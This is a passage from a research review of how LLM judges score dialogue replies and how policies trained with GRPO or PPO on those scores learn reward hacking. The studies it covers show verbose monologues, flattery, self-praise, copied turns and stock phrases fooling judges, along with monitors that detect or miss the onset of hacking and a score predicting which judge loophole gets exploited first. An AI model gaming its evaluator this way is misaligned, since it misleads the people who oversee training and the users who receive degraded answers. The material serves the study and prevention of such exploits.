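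Telling a judge to ignore length may not remove its length bias. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compare whole job interviews and decide which was less likely to be AI-generated. The prompt included an instruction not to consider conversation length. Longer interviews did slightly worse, but interviews with longer utterances did better, and that effect was stronger. An instruction to ignore conversation length may therefore leave a bias toward longer utterances, and a policy controls utterance length at each turn.

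The study had no human raters and no comparison without the instruction, so it is unclear whether people share this preference or whether the instruction helped. The effect may not come from length. The judges strongly preferred interviews produced by two models in conversation to those produced from a single prompt. If the two-model interviews also had longer utterances, length would appear to matter even if the judges ignored it.

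### Judges and the people in the conversation

In most of these studies, the human raters are outsiders who read or listen to someone else's conversation. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, instead used the participants' own reports. Their data were 1,636 recorded conversations of at least 25 minutes between strangers, who afterwards filled in surveys about how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well it went. Four open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, scored each conversation from 0 to 10 and also compared conversations in pairs.

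The table shows how often each judge identified the conversation that participants had rated as more successful. "Clear pairs" contain one of the most successful conversations and one of the least successful. In "ordinary pairs", the two conversations only need to differ by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The audio model received the recordings, and the other models received transcripts.

| Judge | Correlation (ρ) with participants | Ordinary pairs: from scores | Ordinary pairs: direct comparison | Clear pairs: from scores | Clear pairs: direct comparison |
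|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (audio) | 0.32 | 66.3% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 62.8% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.24 | 66.4% | 52.2% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Always choose the longer transcript | – | 61.3% | 61.3% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

Comparing conversations directly had no clear advantage. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time, so they performed close to chance. The best correlation, 0.32, is modest, even though Züfle and colleagues report only the best prompt for each model. On ordinary pairs, the judges did little better than a rule that picks the longer transcript.

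That rule works because the strangers who talked longer tended to rate their conversations as more successful. The opposite rule works on a second data set, which contains 200 calls in which a person books or changes a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Outside raters compared the calls, and choosing the shorter one matched their majority verdict on task success 65.0% of the time. Individual raters matched the verdict of the others 84.2% of the time, but the best judge only 64.7%. A judge with a fixed preference for longer conversations would therefore seem to agree well with people on the first data set and poorly on the second.

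Züfle and colleagues also propose putting different judges on a common scale by multiplying each judge's scores by one constant and adding another. They choose the constants so that the judge's scores on 32 reference conversations have the same distribution as the human ratings. This makes averages from different judges comparable, but if the multiplier is positive, the rescaling can't change which conversation wins or the advantages in GRPO.

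### Seeing a feature and weighing it

Two judges may disagree about which reply is better because they assess the replies' attributes differently or because they give the same attributes different weights. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate these two causes. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 isolated pairs of responses and asked for an overall winner in each. In separate prompts, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, warmth or factual accuracy. They asked each of these questions with the responses in both orders and kept only the answers that stayed the same.

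They then fitted a model that predicts a judge's overall choices from its attribute judgements:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each *d* is +1 if the judge finds more of that attribute in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, *b* is a constant, and the weights *w* measure how much each attribute counts towards the judge's verdict.

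Cao and colleagues included 19 judges in their main comparison after excluding two small models with severe position bias. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attributes when they chose the same winner and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For example, the judges split eight to eleven over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the first more insightful. The fitted weights differed considerably between judges, and for most attributes the differences were larger than estimation error would explain.

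When two judges chose different winners for a pair, they still agreed 96% of the time on which response was wordier. They agreed only 66% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64% on which was more factually accurate, when guessing would give 50%. So when two judges differ in length bias, the difference is almost entirely in how much weight they give length. A developer can hope to correct such a bias by changing that weight. Changing weights won't help a judge that can't tell which of two replies is accurate, because it needs better information or more ability. In an extreme case from *MTalk-Bench*, judges that heard raw audio had almost no correlation with people on background sounds but did well once a transcript described the sounds.

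The high agreement applies only to differences that both judges see consistently. When two judges chose different winners, 22% of attribute comparisons met this condition. When judges gave a single answer per question on the same pairs, they agreed no more often on attributes (76.5%) than on winners (76.7%). If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, they agreed less on attributes than on winners. The data therefore support the view that judges disagree partly because they weight attributes differently, but not that this is the main reason.

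Cao and colleagues also had seven people rate 23 selected pairs. The raters agreed with each other on 92% of attribute comparisons but only 62% of overall winners. So people, too, can agree on a reply's attributes but disagree on whether those attributes make it better.

### Whose judgement is the standard

The size of a judge's length bias depends on the preference labels it is compared with, and the data sets used for *JudgeProfile* differ in how often their labels favour the longer response. In one data set, an AI model preferred the longer response 79% of the time. In another, whose labels come from a benchmark, the longer response is preferred 27% of the time. The same judge could therefore show a strong bias against length when compared with the first set of labels and a strong bias towards it when compared with the second.

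Outside annotators are the most common choice because they are easy to recruit, but they have to guess what the user felt. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that their ratings of supposedly separate qualities tended to reflect one overall impression (a halo effect). If annotators who like a reply rate it highly on everything, researchers can't use their scores to tell which quality the judge weighs wrongly.

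Trained annotators may be more careful, but that depends largely on their instructions. Deng and colleagues gave their annotators the same prompts and rubric they gave GPT-4o. This fairly tests whether GPT-4o applies the rubric as people would, but it can't reveal errors in the rubric itself.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had professional writers compose hundreds of dialogues, used language models to write alternative versions of individual turns, and had five annotators rate each one as reasonable or not. Single LLM judges were unreliable when compared with these ratings. In a pilot, annotators were also asked which of two turns was more reasonable, but they couldn't answer consistently when both turns made sense in the conversation, so the final study dropped that question.

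GRPO depends on the judge's ranking of the candidate responses for a turn. When people have no stable preference among those candidates, any consistent ranking by the judge reflects a bias that people don't share, and choosing different annotators would not produce a better ranking.

Users know best whether a conversation helped them. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that most automatic evaluation measures generic quality or the preferences of a whole population, and instead estimates how satisfied a particular user is with each turn. This suits dialogue, where one user wants a long explanation and another a single line. But satisfaction is a poor standard where users can't check what they hear, so facts have to be judged by someone who knows the answer. A baker, for example, may enjoy being told that she has good instincts and not know that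 the oven temperature is wrong until the loaf burns.

### Correlation and cause

Even with the right standard, these comparisons rarely identify which feature of a reply caused a judge to depart from it. Claude Sonnet's replies in EYT-Bench may have earned extra points for their florid empathy, their length or something else. Deng and colleagues suspect that long replies inflated the engagement scores of two chatbots, whose replies averaged 170 and 112 tokens. But GPT-4o scored higher with 64 tokens, and the effect of length can't be isolated by comparing five chatbots that differ in many other ways. To isolate a cause, both people and judges need to rate pairs of replies edited to vary the suspected feature, like the pairs Bharadwaj and colleagues used for standalone answers.

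A judge's correlation with human raters can also increase while training makes the bias worse. Suppose the policy in the example with four users learns to open every reply with an affirmation. The judge's scores are then one point above people's, but they rise and fall exactly as people's do, so the correlation increases from 0.98 to 1. Similarly, in the human evaluation of Sotopia-RL, the correlation was highest for the model that GPT-4o overrated most.

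## Dialogue models trained on judge rewards

Comparing a judge with human raters shows what the judge gets wrong, but only training runs show what a policy learns from it. The runs in this section used ordinary judges with their existing biases, so nobody knew in advance which habits to expect.

### Predicting what a person says next

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to continue conversations as a person would. They used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short written conversations on everyday topics such as work and school. They cut the training conversations at every turn to get 76,052 examples, each with a history and the reply that a person wrote. The model played one of the speakers, not an assistant, and nobody responded to its replies, so the study tested single turns.

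For each history, the policy wrote 16 candidate replies. The judge, another copy of the same small model, compared each candidate with the real reply and gave it two scores from 0 to 1. *Semantic similarity* measured whether the candidate had the same meaning and intent as the real reply, and *information completeness* measured whether it contained all the relevant information. The reward was the sum of the two scores. One version of the policy replied directly, and another wrote out its reasoning first.

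Gandhi and colleagues also trained two models without a judge. One learned by supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the real replies. The other wrote a thought *z* before replying, and training maximised the average log-probability of the real reply *y* given the history *x* and that thought:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Training on this objective makes the real reply more probable after a given thought and reinforces the thoughts that best predict it. For example, a thought about a mother's worry for her sick child is useful only if it makes her actual next sentence easier to predict. The method is called latent reasoning here because it treats the thought as a hidden variable.

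Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real human replies, without being told which was which. The published percentages suggest that a tie counted as half a win, so a model that people couldn't tell from a human would score about 50%.

| Training | Final judge reward (maximum 2) | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
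| Judge, without reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Latent reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, yet the annotators never preferred a reply from either judge-trained model. With no wins in 100 replies, the true win rate is probably below 3%, far less than the untrained model's 36.5%. This gap is so large that having only two annotators hardly matters. Latent reasoning's 2.5-point lead over supervised fine-tuning could easily be chance, because each method's win rate could be off by up to about 10 points.

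The log-probabilities are harder to interpret. If they are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the untrained model gave each token of a real reply a typical probability of 2.8%. Judge training lowered this to 1.2% without reasoning and to 0.004% with it. Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a policy on a few kinds of reply, so the probability of any other sensible reply would fall even if those few were excellent.

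The figure for the reasoning model may also exaggerate the damage. Suppose half of the model's thoughts give the real reply a probability of 0.1, and the other half settle on a different reply and give the real one 0.00001. The overall probability is 0.05, which has a logarithm of −3.0, but the average of the two logarithms is −6.9. If Gandhi and colleagues averaged logarithms in the evaluation as they did in training, the −10.2 is partly due to this averaging. They conclude that reasoning amplifies reward hacking, but the human comparison can't confirm this because both judge-trained models already scored zero.

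### What the judge-trained models wrote

Gandhi and colleagues describe the replies as verbose and over-accommodating. In their examples, the model without reasoning gives an implausibly long monologue full of side issues and repetition. The model with reasoning is excessively polite and keeps affirming what the other speaker says. Other exploits during training were needless clarifying questions, word-for-word copies of recent turns, and several alternative replies in parentheses.

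Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and tried adding a reward based on length, but this led to new exploits. The pattern resembles the reward bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe, although Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how one exploit replaced another.

### Judge bias or a badly chosen rubric?

The judge was given the real reply, much as the judge in TARL was given the correct database operations. This should have left little room for the judge's own preferences, but the completeness criterion penalises only omissions, not additions. In one conversation, a speaker's cat has run away. The real reply expresses hope that she will come back and asks whether the speaker might get another pet. A reply that does both, then goes on to discuss posters, neighbours and cat food, still deserves full marks for completeness.

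The policy has no access to the real reply, so its best strategy under this criterion is to mention everything a person might plausibly say. Offering several replies in parentheses is an extreme version of this. A careful human applying the same criterion would reward it too, so the problem is an error in the rubric rather than a judge bias.

The similarity criterion should have counteracted this, because a monologue that happens to contain the real reply doesn't have the same meaning. Apparently it didn't. Completeness can contribute at most 1 point, so a total of 1.8 means that the judge gave the reasoning model at least 0.8 for similarity on average. That is hard to believe, given how unpredictable people's replies are. In another conversation, a mother notices her child's rash, offers to take the child to the doctor and asks about a bruise. Even the latent-reasoning model, which did best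 with the annotators, instead had her call the doctor and promise to stay at home. The judge was probably far too lenient. (For the model without reasoning, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.4, which is weaker evidence.)

Gandhi and colleagues also found that all these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. They give no figures, but if Claude scored the same two criteria, part of the reward must have come from a weakness of the small judge, so both the rubric and the judge seem to be at fault. The researchers could have found out how much each contributed by asking people to score the exploits on the two criteria.

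They chose this reward after comparing judges' scores with human scores for 50 samples on four criteria before training. Even the scores from Claude, the strongest judge, correlated with human scores at only 0.34 on intentionality and 0.35 on style, so they dropped both. They kept similarity and completeness, where Claude's correlations were above 0.5. Dropping criteria that the judge couldn't assess was reasonable, but the remaining reward didn't measure whether a reply sounded like a person, and the annotators later chose the reply that was more natural and appropriate.

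They then chose the small Qwen model because its scores on the two remaining criteria correlated with Claude's at above 0.5. The paper does not report how well Qwen's scores correlate with people's, and the correlation with Claude's is only weak evidence of that. If Qwen correlates with Claude at 0.5 and Claude correlates with people at 0.5, the correlation between Qwen and people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

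### Other possible causes

A weak KL penalty let the policy move far from its starting model. (The paper gives the coefficient as 0.001 in the main text and 0.01 in the table of settings.) A stronger penalty would probably have slowed the drift. The weak penalty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the latent-reasoning run had no KL penalty and still produced natural replies. The comparison isn't perfect, since latent reasoning also trains directly on the real replies, which helps keep the policy close to human writing.

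The optimiser is a less likely cause of the monologues. Gandhi and colleagues list Dr. GRPO as their training loss. Its standard form leaves out the division by the standard deviation and a length adjustment that can make ordinary GRPO favour long, low-scoring replies. If they used that form, neither step can be the cause.

The policy and the judge also started as the same model, which may have helped the policy find replies that the judge scored highly. No run tested this with a different judge. The result may also be less severe for an assistant, since someone who asks for advice may want several paragraphs. In DailyDialog, people exchange a sentence or two at a time, so a long reply is almost always out of place.

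### Personas that stay consistent

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) reports large gains from training a user simulator with a judge that scores every utterance. The goal was to keep the simulator in character, because simulated people who drift out of character can ruin the training of other models. In earlier work involving two of the same researchers, a simulated student was easily talked into a learning style that was easier to teach, which led to reward hacking.

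The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, played a chat partner, a student or a therapy patient with a written persona. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged whether each line contradicted the persona, seeing only the persona and that line. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy was trained with PPO, using these verdicts as rewards. The table shows the share of lines that the judge found consistent in new conversations of 10 to 60 lines.

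| Role | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and judge rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 62% | 98% | 98% |
| Student | 82% | 83% | 99% |
| Patient | 66% | 56% | 90% |

Judge rewards added nothing to the chat partner's score but a great deal to the student's and the patient's. However, the evaluation used the same measure and judge as the training, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would also have scored well.

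Human raters checked 75 lines, 30 of them from the trained models, and Abdulhai and colleagues say these ratings support the gains. In their tables of human ratings, the judge and the raters agreed 80% of the time on average, though the text gives 77%. This agreement supports the judge's verdicts on individual lines, but it isn't a comparison of the model before and after training.

A model can also earn the reward with lines that reveal nothing about the speaker, because such lines can't contradict a persona. In one sample dialogue, a simulated woman thanks her partner for sharing a passion for nature and calls this dedication inspiring. The judge found the line consistent with her persona, although almost anyone could have said it.

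Another sample dialogue shows a more serious problem. Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes, talks to a therapist. After the therapist patiently asks several questions, he admits that he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends to be. The judge marked this admission as inconsistent with his persona, though in real therapy it would probably count as progress. A simulated patient trained on such judgments could learn never to open up, whatever the therapist does, and a therapist model trained on that patient would get no reward for helping. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes.

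Some indirect evidence suggests that this happened. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations per role after training and gave the patients 40% for adaptivity, compared with 72% for the chat partners and 75% for the students. Without ratings of the untrained patients, though, we don't know whether training caused the difference. On AlpacaEval 2, a test with standalone instructions, the trained model's answers were only about 3% longer than before, and its win rate hardly changed.

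### Emotional support

*PEER* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) trains a model to comfort people in distress. Before each reply, the model analyses the conversation, infers the person's emotional state and chooses a strategy. The judge, a generative reward model trained on almost 22,000 human annotations, awards half a point for each of these three steps that is sound, and half a point if the reply is at least as good as a reference reply. Output in the correct format earns a full point, so the quality of the reply determines only half a point out of three.

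Training began with supervised fine-tuning and continued with GRPO on the judge's rewards. The untrained model in the table received a prompt asking for the same three steps. LLM judges gave the scores in the first and third rows. The second row shows a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a conversation of up to 20 rounds.

| Measure | Untrained | Fine-tuned | With judge rewards | With judge rewards and a repetition penalty |
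|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (ESC-Eval) | 83.8 | 74.0 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Simulated user's emotional state (SAGE) | 68.4 | 26.0 | 73.5 | 85.1 |
| Diversity (ESC-Eval) | 61.3 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 78.5 |
| Similarity to reference replies (BERTScore) | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |

Training on judge rewards raised the first two scores far above the fine-tuned model's, but much of that gain only reversed the damage from fine-tuning. Similarity to the reference replies, measured on single turns, didn't change. This isn't evidence for or against the gains, because similarly worded replies can differ a lot in how comforting they are.

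Wang, Liu and colleagues report that replies became increasingly repetitive late in training. This claim rests on what they observed during training, because their published scores show higher diversity after training on judge rewards than before it, even without the repetition penalty. If they are right, the judge may still not be responsible, since reinforcement learning can narrow a policy's range even when a program checks the answers instead of a judge. A judge's preferences are more likely to affect which phrases the policy repeats.

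To reduce repetition, they divide each reply's reward by two factors:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{(1 + \tau s_i^{\text{history}})(1 + \tau s_i^{\text{group}})}$$

The two *s* terms are the reply's average similarity to earlier turns and to the other candidates in its group. The factor τ is close to 1 when the candidates are long and close to 0 when they are very short, so that the policy can still produce "hello" and "goodbye" without a penalty. When τ is 1, the reward for a reply with similarities of 0.5 and 0.8 falls from 2.5 to 2.5/(1.5 × 1.8), or about 0.93.

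When combined with GRPO, the penalty can favour the least typical candidate in a group, but it can't penalise the whole group for being uniform. If all the candidates are equally repetitive, the formula divides their rewards by the same number, and GRPO cancels this out when it divides by the standard deviation.

Two models other than the training judge, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored the conversations and played the simulated users. But GPT-4o had also written candidate replies and rewritten dialogues for the training data, so it may have favoured a style that it had helped to create. Three human annotators compared PEER's replies with those of GPT-4o and two open models in 200 cases and found them competitive. They didn't compare PEER with its own fine-tuned version, so their verdict doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's rewards.

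In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained support models with a judge that scores each reply on relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety. These scores make up a third of the reward. The rest depends on the format and on naming the user's emotion correctly. GPT-5-mini then evaluated the models on the same five criteria.

Most of the improvement came before the judge was involved. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's empathy score from 2.59 to 3.74, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 3.79. The largest gain from reinforcement learning was in persona consistency, which rose from 4.39 to 4.64. For the smallest Gemma model, relevance and safety fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues also tried a reward model trained on preference judgements, which lowered the Qwen model's empathy score to 3.10. Three psychology experts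 preferred the finished Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to a specialised support model in most comparisons, but they didn't compare it with the version that had only supervised fine-tuning.

### Accurate judges that failed in training

*Echo-N1*, which describes a companion model from the company NatureSelect, tried several judges and found that accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to which would work. To reward replies that sound human, it first used leading language models to judge whether a person or a machine had written each reply. The reward kept rising while the policy produced strange text that fooled the judge.

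The developers collected these outputs to test other judges. GPT-5 classified 28% of them correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 12.5% correctly. The developers also trained two judges of their own.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary replies | Accuracy on the collected exploits | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the reply alone | 91% | 91% | Severe reward hacking |
| Also sees the conversation | 89% | 31% | Usable |

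The judge that recognised nearly all the old exploits failed because the policy learned a new exploit, the natural-sounding but illogical replies mentioned earlier. A developer who chose between the judges by their accuracy on known exploits would have picked the wrong judge.

Something similar happened with the reward for empathy. The developers trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data. On their test set, the scalar model identified the preferred reply 98% of the time and the generative model 93%, although the generative model was counted correct only if it chose the preferred reply in both orders. When the developers trained the dialogue model with the scalar reward, its replies reached the maximum length within a few steps. They traced this to their preference data, in which the preferred replies were usually longer. A reward model could therefore do very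 well on the test by relying partly on length.

The generative model caused no such jump in length. This doesn't prove that written reasoning protects against length bias, because the two reward models also differed in other ways. The generative model compared each reply with a reference reply and gave a reward of 0 or 1, and the developers found that both of these changes also made the scalar model harder to exploit. The run with the generative model also included the reward for sounding human.

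### Reports of flattery and self-praise

Wang, Hao and colleagues, who add known biases to judges, note that developers of rubric-trained systems have reported length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone. They cite six papers, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* and *Writing-Zero* (both 2025), but do not say which paper reported which problem or how often each occurred. None of the six titles mentions conversation, and two refer to other tasks (writing and search).

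Self-praise may work because a judge that checks a reply against written criteria can treat the reply's claim to meet them as evidence that it does. If the rubric asks for complete advice, a policy might earn a point by adding that its answer covers everything the user needs to know, even though that sentence doesn't help the user with the bread dough.

These reports are good evidence that such habits can arise when nobody has tampered with the judge. They don't show how common the habits are, because developers who saw nothing unusual had less reason to write about it. The causes are also hard to establish afterwards because, as Wang, Hao and colleagues point out, the true quality of a reply is usually unknown, a judge's biases are mixed together, and nobody knows exactly when the hacking began.

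## Training experiments with known judge errors

The cause of a habit is hard to establish after an ordinary training run, so some researchers introduce a known error by adding a bonus to the judge's score. They train one policy with the bonus and another without it, and keep everything else the same. If a habit appears only in the first policy, the bonus caused it. Researchers can also leave the judge unchanged and measure its errors on tasks with known answers. In one experiment of this kind in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers to new problems before training and 91% afterward, but the policy's accuracy did not detectably improve.

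Three larger studies from 2026 control the errors more closely. One adds a bonus to the judge's score, one edits individual verdicts, and one varies how often the policy writes replies that fool the judge. All three use single-turn tasks. Even when the prompt is a medical conversation, the policy writes one reply and nobody responds to it. The last step of Sotopia-RL also trains the policy on single replies, so findings about which habits a policy learns under GRPO, and how fast, should carry over to a dialogue turn with a fixed history. The studies don't cover how a habit affects the rest of the conversation, for example when a user tires of being praised and stops asking questions.

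### A bonus of half a point

In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues introduced CHERRL, a test environment that uses two judges. The first scores a reply against a rubric, from 0 to 1. The second only checks whether the reply has a chosen feature, and its verdict *b* is 1 if so and 0 if not. The policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

A mediocre reply with the feature, scoring 0.5 from the first judge, therefore ties with a perfect reply that lacks it.

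Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on either VerInstruct, a set of instructions with detailed constraints, or health questions from HealthBench. They gave a bonus for one feature per run: particular words or stock phrases, a tone of kind wishes and reassurance, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. They also trained a policy on each task without a bonus.

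The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring replies with the feature had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common step. The thresholds for the average bonus ran from 0.08 to 0.12, equivalent to 16 to 24% of all replies earning the bonus.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
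|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good replies (those with a clean score above 0.5) with its odds in the rest. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. If 10% of good replies and 17% of the others contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83), or 0.54.

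Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that a policy learns to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the favored feature tends to occur in good replies, because training for quality also reinforces that feature. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' formula for the early spread of a habit, in which a loss of quality offsets part of the bonus.

The evidence for the link is weaker than it looks in the table. Within each task, the order of the onsets matches the order of the ratios, which would happen by chance one time in 36. But the two self-praise runs account for most of the spread, and self-praise may have started late because it was rare initially. Wang, Hao and colleagues also report that the link holds with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonus sizes, they tested only wording on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct, and format had the higher odds ratio but the later onset.

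A larger bonus sped up discovery. For wording on HealthBench, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. After onset, how fast a habit grew depended more on whether the policy could produce it than on the size of the bonus. With the 0.5 bonus, the stock phrase on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of top-scoring replies in 18 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers directly asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95 to 100%.

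No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy almost never wrote kind wishes when following instructions, or a rigid format when answering health questions, and so rarely earned the bonus. They expect longer training would have changed this, but they didn't test it.

### Damage that a general benchmark missed

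The policies were trained on health questions, then tested on HealthBench and on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM compares a model's answers with another model's.

| Training on health questions | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for wording | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for tone | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

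The bonuses for wording and tone eliminated most of what the policy would have gained from training, and the bonus for self-praise left it well below the untrained model. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but a drop from 47.4 to 36.1 is hard to explain by chance.

Arena-Hard showed no harm from rewarding wording or tone and only part of the harm from rewarding self-praise. On VerInstruct, the bonus for self-praise cut the policy's score on IFBench, where programs check whether a reply follows its instructions, from 33.3 to 23.7. Yet its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the LLM judge in Arena-Hard gives higher scores for some of the same features that the bonus rewarded. If so, a developer who trains on one judge's scores and checks the result with another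 may see no problem. Arena-Hard may also have missed some of the harm because it tests other skills and a model that scores about 10 has little room to fall.

The "clean" judge lacks the planted bonus but isn't free of bias. Two of the researchers scored replies from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, about the size of the average bonus at the onset of hacking. This average ignores whether the judge's scores were higher or lower than the researchers', so it doesn't indicate whether the clean judge also favors self-praise. If it does, the clean score understates the damage.

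### Finding the onset in training logs

Because it is known when hacking began in each CHERRL run, researchers can use the runs to test whether someone reading the training logs would have noticed it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detection agent to do this, an LLM with tools for reading samples, counting words and running its own code. It can read the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It typically compares early and late replies, guesses which habit has grown, counts how often that habit appears at several training steps, and then searches more closely where the count starts to rise.

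The better of two versions flagged all six runs where hacking occurred. Four of its onset estimates fell within the range given by the 12 pairs of thresholds, and the other two were five and six steps early. Reading the log of one run cost about five cents. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, also flagged all six runs, but some of its onset estimates were far off. With the Haiku model, it placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench 302 steps too early.

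A simpler monitor read three replies at each of 16 fixed steps and missed all three HealthBench runs. Showing it the scores didn't help. A health answer that ends with a reassuring phrase looks normal by itself, so the habit is visible only as a change over time. The same would be true of a dialogue model that picked up the habit of saying "Great question!"

The test doesn't measure the agent's rate of false alarms because all six logs contained hacking, though the two runs without hacking could have provided an estimate. It also plants only habits that leave countable traces, such as a fixed phrase, and an increasingly deferential tone might not leave any. Even with these planted habits, the agent sometimes dated the change correctly but misdescribed it. For example, it attributed the change in the tone run to padding with comments about the reply itself.

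### Which weakness the policy exploits first

The two CHERRL settings without hacking suggest that a judge's error does nothing until the policy writes replies that trigger it. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a score that developers can calculate before training. The *exposure* of a pattern is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

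*N* is the number of replies per training step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's replies that show the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of those replies that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of replies with the pattern that the judge wrongly rewards per step.

Lyu and colleagues used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. They studied 14 kinds of reply that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept, such as stray symbols or bare claims to be correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind on 471 problems, without planting these errors in the judges.

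The researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, because it rarely wrote them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 replies). They fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting policies, so a pattern's frequency varied independently of how often judges accepted it.

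The policy began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns. They chose the patterns so that the one with higher exposure either had the lower false-positive rate or was written less often. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

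Exposure is less clearly better than false-positive rate alone at predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs of the core experiment, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 94% of the time.

Difficulty made a large difference. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. The explanation lies in how GRPO compares replies within a group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of eight replies, each accepted reply gets an advantage of

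$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An empty reply has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one of eight replies that the judge accepts, and about 0.7 when it is one of five accepted. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time scores above the average reply on a hard problem and below it on an easy one, so training will suppress it on easy problems. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the gap.

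Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern later became common too, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most replies in a group show the first pattern, it no longer scores above average, so a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can overtake it. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won before, and the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original. Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar result with their dialogue model when they filtered out the simpler exploits.

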